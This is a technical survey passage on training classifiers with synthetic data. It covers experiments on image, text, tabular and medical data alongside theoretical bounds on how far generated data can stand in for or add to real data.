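Training a classifier on synthetic data alone and testing it on real data directly measures what it loses. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, replacing each ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class. Accuracy on real test images fell from 73.09% to 42.65% with BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the time, and to 54.83% with VQ-VAE-2, although BigGAN-deep had a much better FID. Text-to-image models later let researchers copy a dataset from its class names alone. Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, built a replica of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion and trained a classifier on it that reached 42.9% accuracy, against 76.1% for real images. *Synthetic Data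 from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.24% accuracy on Ravuri and Vinyals's test with a fine-tuned version of Google's Imagen, about four points below their figure for real images.

### Newer image generators, weaker classifiers

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests whether the large improvements in image generators since then have closed the rest of the gap, using thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and generated 500 images per class with each model, or 100,000 images per training set. They set the guidance scale to 2.0 for every model and used 50 denoising steps, or four for distilled models, which learn to imitate a slower model in a few steps.

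The researchers used two kinds of prompts. One was just the class name. The other added a two- or three-sentence description of a real training image, written by a language model. They treat these captions as a best case, because people who need synthetic data usually don't have the real images to describe.

They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set for 80 epochs, kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out images from the same generator, and tested it on 10,000 real images. The table shows some of the results for class-name prompts. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

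| Training images | Released | Real test images | Own synthetic test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 34.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% | 21.1 |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% | 88.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 53.2 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 76.2 |
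| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 68.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 88.0 |

The classifier trained on the oldest model's images is the most accurate, and the one trained on the newest model's images is the least accurate. Accuracy falls unevenly between them, with Stable Diffusion 3.0 beating both 2023 models and Lumina 2.0 beating Flux-dev. The differences are much too large to come from the choice of test images, which at this sample size can shift accuracy by only about a percentage point. Classifiers also tended to be less accurate when their training images came from models that score higher on standard tests of prompt following.

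The fourth column rules out a failure to learn, because the network trained on Qwen-Image pictures labels new Qwen-Image pictures almost perfectly. On synthetic data alone, it looks better than the network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its accuracy on real photographs is less than a quarter of that network's.

### Narrow images and easy classes

The researchers' explanation is that newer models generate images from a narrow part of the real distribution that favours attractive pictures. When the prompt is only a class name, recent models tend to put a single object in the centre of a plain or blurred background. If all the synthetic teapots look like that, a network can tell teapots from buckets by any of several cues, and training doesn't push it to learn the ones that still work when a real teapot is half hidden on a crowded shelf.

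Density and coverage compare synthetic images with real ones, using the features of a pretrained image model to define a small neighbourhood around each real image. Density counts how many synthetic images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one synthetic image nearby. Classifiers trained on synthetic images did better on real photographs when coverage was high and density was low. Many of the poor generators had high density, meaning they crowded their images around a few typical real ones.

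The second measurement reverses the experiment: a classifier is trained on real photographs and tested on synthetic images. It labels the synthetic images well, and it does better on those from newer generators. So the individual images are recognisable, and the problem is with the collection as a whole.

This account doesn't fit every model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL have low density and low coverage, which suggests that their images are displaced from the real ones rather than crowded together. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the network gets only 51.6% even on synthetic test images, so its classes are not too easy to separate.

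The paper also attributes the gap between real and synthetic training to texture. The researchers trained one kind of classifier on depth maps, which keep the shapes in an image but remove its colours and surfaces, and another on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show little except texture. The gap was consistently smaller for depth maps. Detailed captions improved the results for shape but hardly changed those for texture.

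Part of the texture problem arises before any image is generated. Latent diffusion models work on compressed images, which a decoder turns back into pixels. In one experiment, real photographs were passed through the compression and decoding stages of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, and classifiers were trained on the output. When the images were filtered to leave only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%. With complete images, it fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. Compression can therefore explain a few points of the gap, but not the decline between 2022 and 2025, because the loss was almost the same for all three models.

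### Guidance, prompts or wrong labels?

The same guidance scale can affect two models very differently, so using one value for every model may not be a fair comparison. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) varied guidance and prompts separately in *Fast and Useful*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on real photographs. The table compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the slow base version of FLUX.2-klein, a much newer model. On the guidance scale used here, 1 means that the sampler follows the prompt without exaggerating it.

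| Generator | Guidance | Class-name prompts | Captions of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 52.1% | 57.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 4 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 2 | 34.8% | 61.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 1 | 45.1% | 63.0% |

Real photographs gave 77.1% with the same number of images. At a guidance of 2, the setting in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the older model leads klein by 17 points with class-name prompts. If klein runs without guidance, the lead shrinks to 7 points. With captions of real images, klein is ahead. Much of the apparent decline therefore comes from sampling newer models with short prompts and some guidance, and it need not reflect what these models can produce. Bartkowiak and colleagues did not test Qwen-Image, so it is unclear how much different settings would improve its 9.9%.

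These results refine the explanation based on narrow images more than they contradict it, since guidance makes the images less varied and detailed captions make them more varied. Guidance does most of its harm in the early denoising steps. When Bartkowiak and colleagues applied it only during the first 10 of klein's 50 steps, accuracy fell by 17.5 points, compared with 21.4 points when they applied it throughout. Applying it only after step 20 did not reduce accuracy. Captions also reduced the loss from guidance, from about 21 points with class names to about 8.

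In the theory, the synthetic distribution G depends on the whole generation procedure, including the prompts and sampler settings, so two people using the same generator can produce very different distributions.

Captions of real images also bring information about P into the synthetic data. To see how much this matters, Bartkowiak and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from the class names and randomly chosen hints about scene and viewpoint, without looking at any photographs. With these prompts, unguided klein reached 42.9%, slightly below its result with bare class names. Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance of 2 also lost about two points. These two models therefore benefited from descriptions of what real photographs contain, not from longer prompts alone.

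Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a class name can have two meanings. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion generated butterflies for "papillon", which in ImageNet is a breed of dog. Adding a dictionary definition to each prompt raised accuracy on 100 classes from 43.1% to 47.9%. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2 without adding definitions raised it from 43.1% to 63.5%. Mislabelled images therefore reduced accuracy, but excessive guidance reduced it about four times as much.

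Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* that supervised classifiers trained on synthetic images did poorly mainly because off-the-shelf models could not generate certain concepts. This may still account for part of the gap, but it explains the decline poorly, because classifiers trained on real photographs recognise images from newer generators more easily. If newer generators drew the wrong object more often, those classifiers would recognise their images less easily.

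### More images from the same generator

The bound for a finite synthetic sample has one term that shrinks as the sample grows and another, 2ε, that doesn't. More synthetic data did not always improve accuracy in experiments either. A classifier trained on images from the fast, distilled version of klein reached 8.4% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 100 images per class, and Bartkowiak and colleagues got 8.4% again with 1,281 per class.

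They then changed the fast model so that its first step lands where the unguided slow model would be partway through generation, and left the later steps alone. Accuracy rose to 18.6% with 100 images per class and to 34.2% with 1,281. Extra images helped once the generator's output was more varied. The larger datasets also gave the classifier more training steps, but so did larger datasets from the unmodified fast model, and those didn't improve accuracy.

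Even with a better generator, accuracy levels off as the number of synthetic images grows. When Sariyildiz and colleagues generated ten times as many images as the real 100-class dataset contains, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 72.4%. It stayed at 72.4% with twenty times as many and reached 73.3% with fifty times as many, below the 87.4% from real photographs.

If the synthetic classes are too easy to separate, making the examples harder should help more than adding more of them. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, steer the generator towards examples that are informative for the classifier at that point in its training. They reached higher accuracy than earlier methods with an eighth as many images on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and with less than a third as many on 100 classes. We would expect this result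 if easy classes caused the gap, but it doesn't prove that they do.

### When synthetic images match real ones

Training only on synthetic data can also beat training on real data. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained a diffusion model on 130,000 real photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The model received a numerical summary of a photograph, computed by a pretrained image network called DINOv2, instead of a class name. A ResNet-50 reached 77.26% accuracy when trained on the real photographs. When trained on generated images, it reached 69.40% with the same number of images and 79.26% with four times as many.

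Two details weaken this result as evidence for synthetic data. Training on real photographs with Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images, gave 81.58% without any generator. The generator also learned from the full real training set and used summaries from a network that had learned from a large outside collection. In the extreme case, as Ravuri and Vinyals pointed out in 2019, a generator that memorises its training set would score exactly as well as the real data. Nothing suggests that this generator merely copied, but its result shows only that one can turn a large real dataset into a good synthetic one, not that the real dataset was unnecessary.

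In a case that depends less on the target data, Bartkowiak and colleagues compared real and synthetic training images for classifying cat and dog breeds. A classifier trained on 3,680 real photographs scored 64.1%, while one trained for the same number of steps on 500 images per breed from unguided Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 65.5%. The real set is small, so a larger synthetic sample can make up for its mismatch with real photographs here. Synthetic training did much worse than real training on food (37.3% against 79.3%) and car models (69.6% against 87.0%), where many more real photographs were available.

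### Text written by language models

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares text classifiers fine-tuned on examples that a language model wrote with ones fine-tuned on examples that people labelled. The two perform alike up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, human data keeps improving the classifier, while the benefit of synthetic data starts to level off. Results from synthetic data also vary more. The researchers suspect that low diversity is the cause, since human texts are more varied and the researchers had not prompted the language model for variety.

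How much performance drops with synthetic data depends on how much judgement the labels involve. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which classifiers trained on real data outperformed those trained on synthetic data on all ten tasks. The gap was small on tasks with little room for opinion and much larger on subjective ones. Showing the language model that generated the data a few real examples first raised the average accuracy of a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa by 8.9% and its macro-F1 by 10.3%.

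*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) suggests the same conclusion, though it mostly compares training on synthetic data with having language models label the test texts directly. The researchers trained a simple logistic regression entirely on synthetic texts in several languages. It matched or beat all the open models on every task except sentiment, which is a fairly subjective label, and it beat GPT-4 on one task.

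Keeping the real texts and having a language model supply only the labels isolates the effect of wrong labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) does this on four benchmark datasets. It describes the losses in accuracy and F1 as modest but warns of other harms. Language-model labels are therefore not a safe substitute for human ones, even when the texts are real and the task looks simple.

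### Tables and medical data

Results for tabular data range from almost no loss to complete failure, and the difference doesn't always show up in accuracy. The next table combines experiments from two papers. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) includes a test of generators that each learned from only 200 real records in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) compares several generators on a benchmark labeled "Manual".

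F1 combines the share of positive cases that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, so it is zero if the classifier finds none. AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 200 real records | 0.814 | 0.564 | 0.855 |
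| Adult | SMOTE | 0.800 | 0.476 | 0.822 |
| Adult | Copula | 0.753 | 0.164 | 0.668 |
| Adult | CTGAN | 0.727 | 0.119 | 0.536 |
| Manual | Real records | 0.931 | 0.644 | 0.946 |
| Manual | Random forest | 0.928 | 0.612 | 0.919 |
| Manual | Gaussian | 0.895 | 0.203 | 0.774 |
| Manual | Independent columns | 0.883 | 0.000 | 0.491 |

On Adult, SMOTE, the simplest method, comes closest to real data. Its interpolated records stay close to the real ones. A copula models each column separately and then adds the dependence between columns. CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, does worst. It trained on 200 records for about seven seconds, so its result is little evidence of what such a network could do with thousands of records.

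Training on CTGAN's synthetic data instead of real data lowers accuracy by less than nine points, but the resulting classifier is no more accurate than a program that always predicts the lower income, because about three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000. Its AUROC of 0.536 shows that it learned almost nothing. In the last row, where the generator ignores the relations between columns, the classifier loses under five points of accuracy but catches no positive cases.

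With the random forest generator, on the other hand, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points and F1 by about 0.03. But *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data* (2025) argues that training on synthetic data and testing on real data does not measure how accurately a generator models the real distribution. When a language model generates the records, leakage is a further concern. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) notes that such models have memorised public datasets word for word, and expects this to inflate their scores.

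A medical example lies between these extremes. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) trains classifiers to recognise standard views in fetal ultrasound. A ResNet-50 trained on 30,000 synthetic images reached 86.1% accuracy, and further training on 9,923 real images raised it to 92.5%. Guidance did not help here either. When the researchers stopped using a separate classifier to steer the diffusion model, synthetic-only accuracy rose for four of the five networks tested.

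### What the 2ε bound allows

By the risk-transfer inequality, the differences in the first table are also lower bounds on ε. For Qwen-Image, ε is at least about 0.88, apart from sampling error, so the bound on excess risk is at least 1.76, which is uninformative because excess risk cannot exceed 1. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, ε is at least about 0.34, so the bound is at least 0.68. The measured loss against real training was 27.5 points. Real training may not find the best network in the class, but even a network that never made a mistake would be only 54.5 points better than the one trained on synthetic data.

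The near-perfect detector of Odunlami and colleagues suggests that the true ε is close to 1 for recent generators, which puts the bound near 2. If ε is also close to 1 for klein, the bound is the same for its classifiers at 23.6% and at 63.0%, even though changes to the prompts and guidance produced that difference. So the bound can't help anyone choose between generators or settings.

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image data was 63.1 points less accurate than the one trained on real data. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy, 72.5 points below real training, so this loss is close to the largest possible for a classifier that does no worse than guessing. The bound is therefore not merely too pessimistic.

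The bound can guarantee losses as small as those found in some experiments only if ε is implausibly small. Guaranteeing a loss no larger than the random forest's 0.3 points of accuracy would require an ε of at most about 0.0014, at which the best possible detector would be right only 50.07% of the time.

The bound also doesn't distinguish between a generator that adds unrealistic examples and one that leaves out real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that mixes perfect real examples with unrelated noise. Like the green papayas, the noise wastes data but need not mislead a flexible classifier. The experiments suggest that recent image generators, given short prompts and some guidance, are more like the model that leaves out the overripe papayas.

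## Does adding synthetic data to real data help?

Adding synthetic data is less risky than replacing real data with it, because the real examples still cover regions that the generative model misses. But it helps only if the resulting classifier is better than one trained on the real examples alone. Adding m synthetic examples to n real ones enlarges the training set, which reduces sampling error, the error due to chance in which examples are drawn. But a share c of the set now comes from G, which can raise the excess risk by up to 2cε under the 0-1 loss.

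Adding synthetic data can lower or raise the error, depending partly on how much real data there is. Suppose that 60% of soft papayas are tasty, and the traveller estimates this share from 100 of them. The estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. A generative model trained on papayas from another island produces soft papayas that are tasty 58% of the time. If the traveller adds 900 of these, the estimate is biased downward by 1.8 points, but its standard deviation is only about 1.5 points, so its typical error falls to 2.4 points. With 10,000 real papayas, the typical error is only 0.5 points without synthetic data, and adding 90,000 synthetic papayas raises it to 1.8.

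### Algorithmic stability

For a neural network we can't work out the sampling error directly, and bounds that depend on the size of F are too loose. Algorithmic stability gives a bound that doesn't refer to F. A training algorithm is β-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the loss of the resulting classifier, on any labelled example, by at most β. An algorithm that averages N examples typically has a β of about 1/N. One that memorises its training examples has a β of 1 under the 0-1 loss, because changing the label of one example reverses the prediction for it.

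If β is small, swapping a training example for a fresh one would hardly change the classifier, so the classifier does about as well on new examples as on its training set. Zheng, Wu and Li, in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023), start from the known result for n real examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the risk and the average training loss is at most a constant times

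β·log(n)·log(1/δ) + M·√(log(1/δ)/n)

This result requires independent draws from P. Synthetic examples follow G instead, and they depend on the real examples if the generative model learned from those. For the first problem, Zheng and colleagues use the risk-transfer inequality, which adds cMε. For the second, they use the fact that the synthetic examples are independent draws once the real ones are fixed. Their bound on the gap, again up to a constant, is

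cMε + [M(√n + √m) + n√m·β]/(n+m) · √(log(1/δ)) + [β(n·log n + m·log m) + M·T·n·log n]/(n+m) · log(1/δ)

where β is now the stability of training on n + m examples. With no synthetic data, the bound reduces to the one for real data.

The new quantity, T, measures how strongly the synthetic data depends on any single real example. It is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the whole synthetic set before and after one real example is replaced and the generative model is refit. T is 0 if the generative model was trained on separate data. If the model only copies its training examples, T is the probability that a given example appears among the m copies, which is about 63% when m = n. In that case, an unusual real example affects the classifier both directly and through its copies.

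### When would synthetic data speed up learning?

Zheng and colleagues derive a condition under which adding synthetic data makes the bound shrink faster as n grows. The distance ε must fall faster than the larger of β·log n and 1/√n. At n = 50,000, 1/√n is 0.0045.

This condition is hard to meet for a generative model trained only on the same n examples. For instance, the best rate for learning a smooth density is always slower than 1/√n, so the condition can hold only if the training algorithm is so unstable that β·log n exceeds 1/√n.

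Zheng and colleagues work through two cases, and the condition fails in both. In the first, each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and the generative model estimates the means and variances directly. The bound falls as log(n)/√n with real data alone and slightly more slowly, as log²(n)/√n, with an equal amount of synthetic data added. In the second, the generative model is a GAN and the classifier is a neural network. Adding synthetic data slows the rate from 1/√n to (log(n)/n)^(1/4) at best. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.0045 and 0.12 at n = 50,000.

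The theory allows a constant-factor gain when n is small and the data has many dimensions. In simulations with ten real examples and 100 dimensions, adding up to 50 synthetic examples per real one greatly reduced the gap between training and test loss. The gap narrowed because the training loss rose towards the test loss, which doesn't mean the classifier improved. The classifier is linear and gets its direction by averaging the inputs, with the sign reversed for one class. Synthetic inputs average out to the real class means, so a very large synthetic sample gives almost exactly the same direction as the real examples.

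### The excess-risk bound, term by term

Kua and Song turn this result into a bound on excess risk by applying it twice, first to the real training algorithm and then to an imaginary one that ignores its data and always returns f_P, the best classifier in F. Because it ignores its data, the imaginary algorithm is perfectly stable. Adding the two gaps bounds the trained classifier's excess risk by a constant times the sum of the terms below. The last column assumes n = m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and M = 1, and sets all hidden constants to 1.

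| Term | What it accounts for | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2cMε | Mismatch between P and G | ε |
| M·√(log(1/δ)/(n+m)) | Sampling error | 0.0055 |
| (1−c)·√m·β·√(log(1/δ)) + [(1−c)·log n + c·log m]·β·log(1/δ) | Sensitivity of training to one example | 0.0023 if β = 1/(n+m) |
| (1−c)·M·T·log n·log(1/δ) | Dependence of the synthetic data on the real data | About 16·T |
| Average loss on the training mixture | Training examples that the classifier gets wrong | 0 if it fits them all |

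With only real data, the sampling term is 0.0077. Doubling the training set with synthetic data reduces it by about 0.0023, but the mismatch term adds ε. Based on these two terms alone, the bound improves only if ε is below 0.0023. At that value, the best possible detector would tell real from synthetic examples with 50.1% accuracy.

The other terms make the condition stricter. The stability terms are larger with synthetic data than without, even when β is one over the size of the algorithm's training set, and the difference accounts for 0.0016 of the 0.0023. The dependence term alone would cancel the gain if T exceeded about 0.00014. Nobody has measured T for a generator used in practice, and Kua and Song don't measure β either. Under the 0-1 loss, the only safe value for β is 1, which makes the stability terms very large.

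The threshold for ε changes a little with the synthetic share. From the first two terms, it is

√(log(1/δ)/n) / (2·(1 + √(1−c)))

which rises from 0.0019 when c is close to 0 to 0.0039 when c is close to 1. A small amount of synthetic data is thus the hardest to justify. The two terms together are always lowest at one end of the range, with either no synthetic data or an unlimited amount. The bound never recommends a share in between, although practitioners often find that a moderate amount works best.

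### The best synthetic share

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, run into the same problem with the standard formulation and blame the sampling noise in the synthetic examples. They remove it by assuming an infinite synthetic sample, whose influence they control with a weight. Their algorithm chooses the classifier with the lowest value of

(1 − c)·(average loss on the n real examples) + c·(expected loss under G)

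The second part acts as a regulariser, which pulls the classifier towards what G implies and away from chance patterns in a small real sample. Stability improves steeply as c rises from zero, because each real example has less influence. The bound on expected risk is the sum of a mismatch term proportional to c·W, where W is a Wasserstein distance, and a stability term that shrinks as c grows. This sum is U-shaped in c, and the best c is at its minimum. If W is zero, the best c is 1. The theorem assumes a limit on how fast classifiers can change, a sufficiently large n and a sufficiently small W.

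For kernel regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes, there is a formula for the best ratio of synthetic to real examples, m/n. This ratio falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so a dataset with 16 times as many real examples should use about half as many synthetic examples per real one. Noisier real labels raise the ratio, and a poorer generator lowers it.

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, where the task is to mark lesions. They trained on 100 real scans and added between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic ones. Validation loss kept falling as they added real scans, but fell and then rose as they added synthetic ones. Stopping the diffusion model early, which leaves noise in the images, made this U shape sharper. The generator had learned from the other scans from the same source, far more than 100, so the synthetic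 scans could contain information that the training set lacked.

The formula for the best ratio is less reliable than the U shape. When Shidani and colleagues computed the noise level from raw pixel values, the formula gave 1.96 synthetic examples per real one, close to the observed best of 2. When they normalised the pixel values, it gave 0.12. They acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend one to two synthetic examples per real one as a rule of thumb.

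Real training data can also come from the wrong place, such as scans from a different organisation. The bound then has a mismatch term for each source, weighted by its share of the data, so adding synthetic data can reduce the total mismatch if G is closer to P than the real training data is. In the corresponding experiment, synthetic scans from a generator trained on the target organisation's data improved the results considerably, but those from a deliberately noisy version of the generator helped less than more real scans from the other organisation.

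Whether there is a finite best amount of synthetic data can also depend on the training algorithm. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026) study data in which each example is a curve, such as a year of daily temperatures. They show that the risks from training on m synthetic curves and on m real ones differ by at most a constant times m^(1−κ)·W, where κ describes how quickly the influence of a single training curve declines as the set grows. If it declines as 1/m, then κ = 1 and generating more curves never makes the bound worse. If it declines more slowly, the penalty grows with m and the bound has a lowest point. With κ = 1, synthetic curves can match n real ones if W is small compared with the risk from n real curves.

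### A bound for a handful of real images

Unlike these bounds, the one in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) is designed for few-shot learning, where each class has only a few real examples. It divides the input space into K regions and bounds the risk of a model f by adding two main quantities to its risk under G. The first is the average difference between the model's outputs for real and synthetic training examples in the same region. The second, local robustness, is how much the model's outputs vary within a region.

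Both quantities depend on the model's outputs, so the bound can still be useful when ε is large. If a model gives similar outputs for a real heron and a synthetic one, it doesn't matter that a detector could tell them apart. Unlike W or ε, these quantities can also be used directly in the training loss, and Nguyen and colleagues add a penalty for each.

As a numerical guarantee, the bound is weak. It also contains the term

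C·(1/√n + 1/√m)·√(2K·log 2 + 2·log(2/δ))

where C is the largest possible loss. Consider 100 classes with 16 real and 500 synthetic images each, and 200 regions. At 95% confidence, this term alone is half of C. The theorem also takes the regions as given, whereas the algorithm finds them by clustering the training images.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, on ten datasets with 16 real images per class. Adding 500 synthetic images per class and the two penalties raised average accuracy from 84.2% to 87.0%. The largest gain was on aircraft models, from 59.3% to 74.3%. Adding the synthetic images without the penalties gave 72.5% on that dataset, so the penalties contributed about two of the 15 points. The synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a huge outside collection before Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned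 it on the real images.

### Where a gain can come from without outside data

If the generator was trained only on the classifier's own training set, then fitting the generator and training the classifier on the mixture together form a randomised algorithm whose only input is the n real examples. By the data-processing inequality, its output can't contain more information about P than those examples do. So if no algorithm can achieve a certain error with n real examples, adding synthetic data won't make that error achievable.

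The model in the papaya example could help because it had learned from another island. If it had learned only from the traveller's 100 papayas, it would make soft papayas tasty at the rate the traveller had already estimated, so adding 900 of its papayas would only add some noise to that estimate.

Generating synthetic data can add assumptions about the classes. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to each of two classes and trains a flexible classifier on a million draws from the curves. The classifier will end up close to the boundary that the curves imply. If the classes do follow bell curves, this will probably beat training the same classifier on the real examples alone, because the synthetic data adds correct information about the classes' shape. If they don't, the assumption adds bias. Ordinary augmentation, which adds flipped, cropped or rotated copies of real images, also relies on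 assumptions, such as that a flipped cat is still a cat.

For deep generators, the assumptions are harder to identify. Kua and Song point out that the generator's architecture and training objective amount to assumptions about images, and that their experiments can't separate the benefit of these assumptions from the benefit of repeating the training set. Repetition can help somewhat, for example when copies of rare examples correct an imbalance between classes.

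### What it means to enlarge a dataset

Although synthetic examples add no information, a slightly enlarged dataset can be hard to distinguish from a larger real one. *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) defines an amplifier, which turns n real examples into n + m, and a verifier, which is given P exactly but not the original n examples. The amplifier succeeds if the distribution of its output is within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the distribution of n + m independent draws from P. These are distributions over whole datasets and include the randomness in drawing the real examples, so the distance can be small even when G is far from P.

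For example, n tosses of a coin with unknown bias give an estimate of the bias that is off by about 1/√n. But an amplifier can add one more toss at the estimated bias and shuffle the results, and the distribution of the n + 1 tosses will be within about 1/n of that of n + 1 real ones. It can also increase the number of tosses by a small fixed fraction. It can't increase the number by a large factor, because the larger set would give a more accurate estimate of the bias than n tosses can.

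Counting synthetic examples as real ones creates false confidence. If 60 of 100 coin tosses are heads, the coin's bias is known to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Simulating 1,000 more tosses with a 0.6 chance of heads and treating all 1,100 as real shrinks the margin to about 3 points, but the simulated tosses add no information about the coin. A training-time guarantee has the same flaw if it treats n real and m synthetic examples as n + m real ones.

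Axelrod and colleagues prove that amplification can add about n/√k examples if P is any distribution over k possible values, and about n/√d if P is a Gaussian in d dimensions with a known covariance and an unknown mean. Both limits are tight up to constants. In the first case, amplification becomes possible with about √k examples, while learning P takes about k. But with 50,000 examples in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, n/√d is only about 900, or 2% more data, and practitioners often add 100% or more.

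Larger additions may still help a classifier, because no training algorithm can distinguish synthetic data from real data as well as the verifier can. Axelrod and colleagues suggest that amplification can help algorithms that are not statistically optimal use the information already in the data. In their example, the task is to estimate how much of the variation in y a linear function of x does not explain. The standard estimator is very noisy when there are barely more examples than dimensions, and adding two synthetic examples made it more accurate.

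### Which classifiers gain

The largest comparison without outside data is by Kua and Song. They trained four generators (a variational autoencoder (VAE), the diffusion models DDPM and VP-SDE, and a flow-matching model) on each of six image datasets, then trained four classifiers from scratch on mixtures of real and synthetic images. Two of the classifiers, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, are convolutional networks, which have more built-in assumptions about images than the vision transformers ViT and Swin-T. The table shows test accuracy on two datasets with 45,000 real training images each. Training always included random crops and flips, so "ordinary augmentation" means an additional set of transformed real images.

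| Dataset | Classifier | Real only | DDPM, m = n | Ordinary augmentation, m = n | DDPM, m = 8n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.85% | 94.51% | 95.11% | 94.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 87.67% | 90.56% | 89.73% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 85.44% | 88.82% | 87.60% | 93.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52% | 86.32% | 85.77% | 91.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.66% | 75.93% | 76.85% | 77.11% |
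| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 58.69% | 63.06% | 61.29% | 73.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 58.66% | 63.93% | 61.41% | 72.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92% | 47.32% | 46.55% | 65.71% |

The classifiers that do worst when trained on real data alone gain the most from adding synthetic data. On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 gains almost 24 points but still finishes 11 points below a ResNet-18 that saw no synthetic data. None of the three weaker networks overtakes ResNet-18 on either dataset, with any generator. This fits the information argument, since the real images already contained enough information for a better classifier and the weaker networks were using them poorly. It also fits Kua and Song's proof that the gain can't exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone.

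Part of the gain comes from longer training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so a training set nine times as large also meant nine times as many training steps. Ordinary augmentation with the same number of steps achieved most of the largest gains without a generator. On both CIFAR datasets, though, a diffusion model produced the best result for each of the three weaker networks.

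On the other datasets, the effects were smaller or less consistent. MNIST left almost no room for improvement, and ordinary augmentation did best. On BloodMNIST's blood-cell images, the gains were about one point or less. On DermaMNIST, adding eight DDPM images per real one lowered the scores of ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2 by between 3.7 and 5.0 points, while the same number of VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18 from 78.35% to 82.83%. The most common class makes up 67% of DermaMNIST's real images and one seventh of the synthetic ones, and this difference alone makes ε at least 0.53. The difference in class balance can't explain the losses, because the ordinary augmentation set had the same balanced classes and improved all four classifiers.

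### Does ε predict the gain?

Kua and Song used 36 classifiers to compute their lower bound on ε, the largest gap between a classifier's real and synthetic test errors. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 0.77 for the VAE, 0.10 for DDPM, 0.06 for flow matching and 0.03 for VP-SDE. At m = n, the VAE's images did not help the weaker networks, and they lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. On five of the six datasets, all but Fashion-MNIST, generators with a larger bound tended to help less. Some of this relation may be an artefact, because the bounds and the gains are calculated from some of the same test errors.

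The size of ε predicts much less than the ranking does. Even the lowest CIFAR-10 estimate, 0.03, is more than ten times the threshold at which the bound improves, so the theory does not predict any of the gains in the table. The true ε may be far larger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained a detector that separated real CIFAR-10 images from those of EDM, a strong diffusion model, with over 98% accuracy. Accuracy that high on fresh images implies an ε of at least 0.96.

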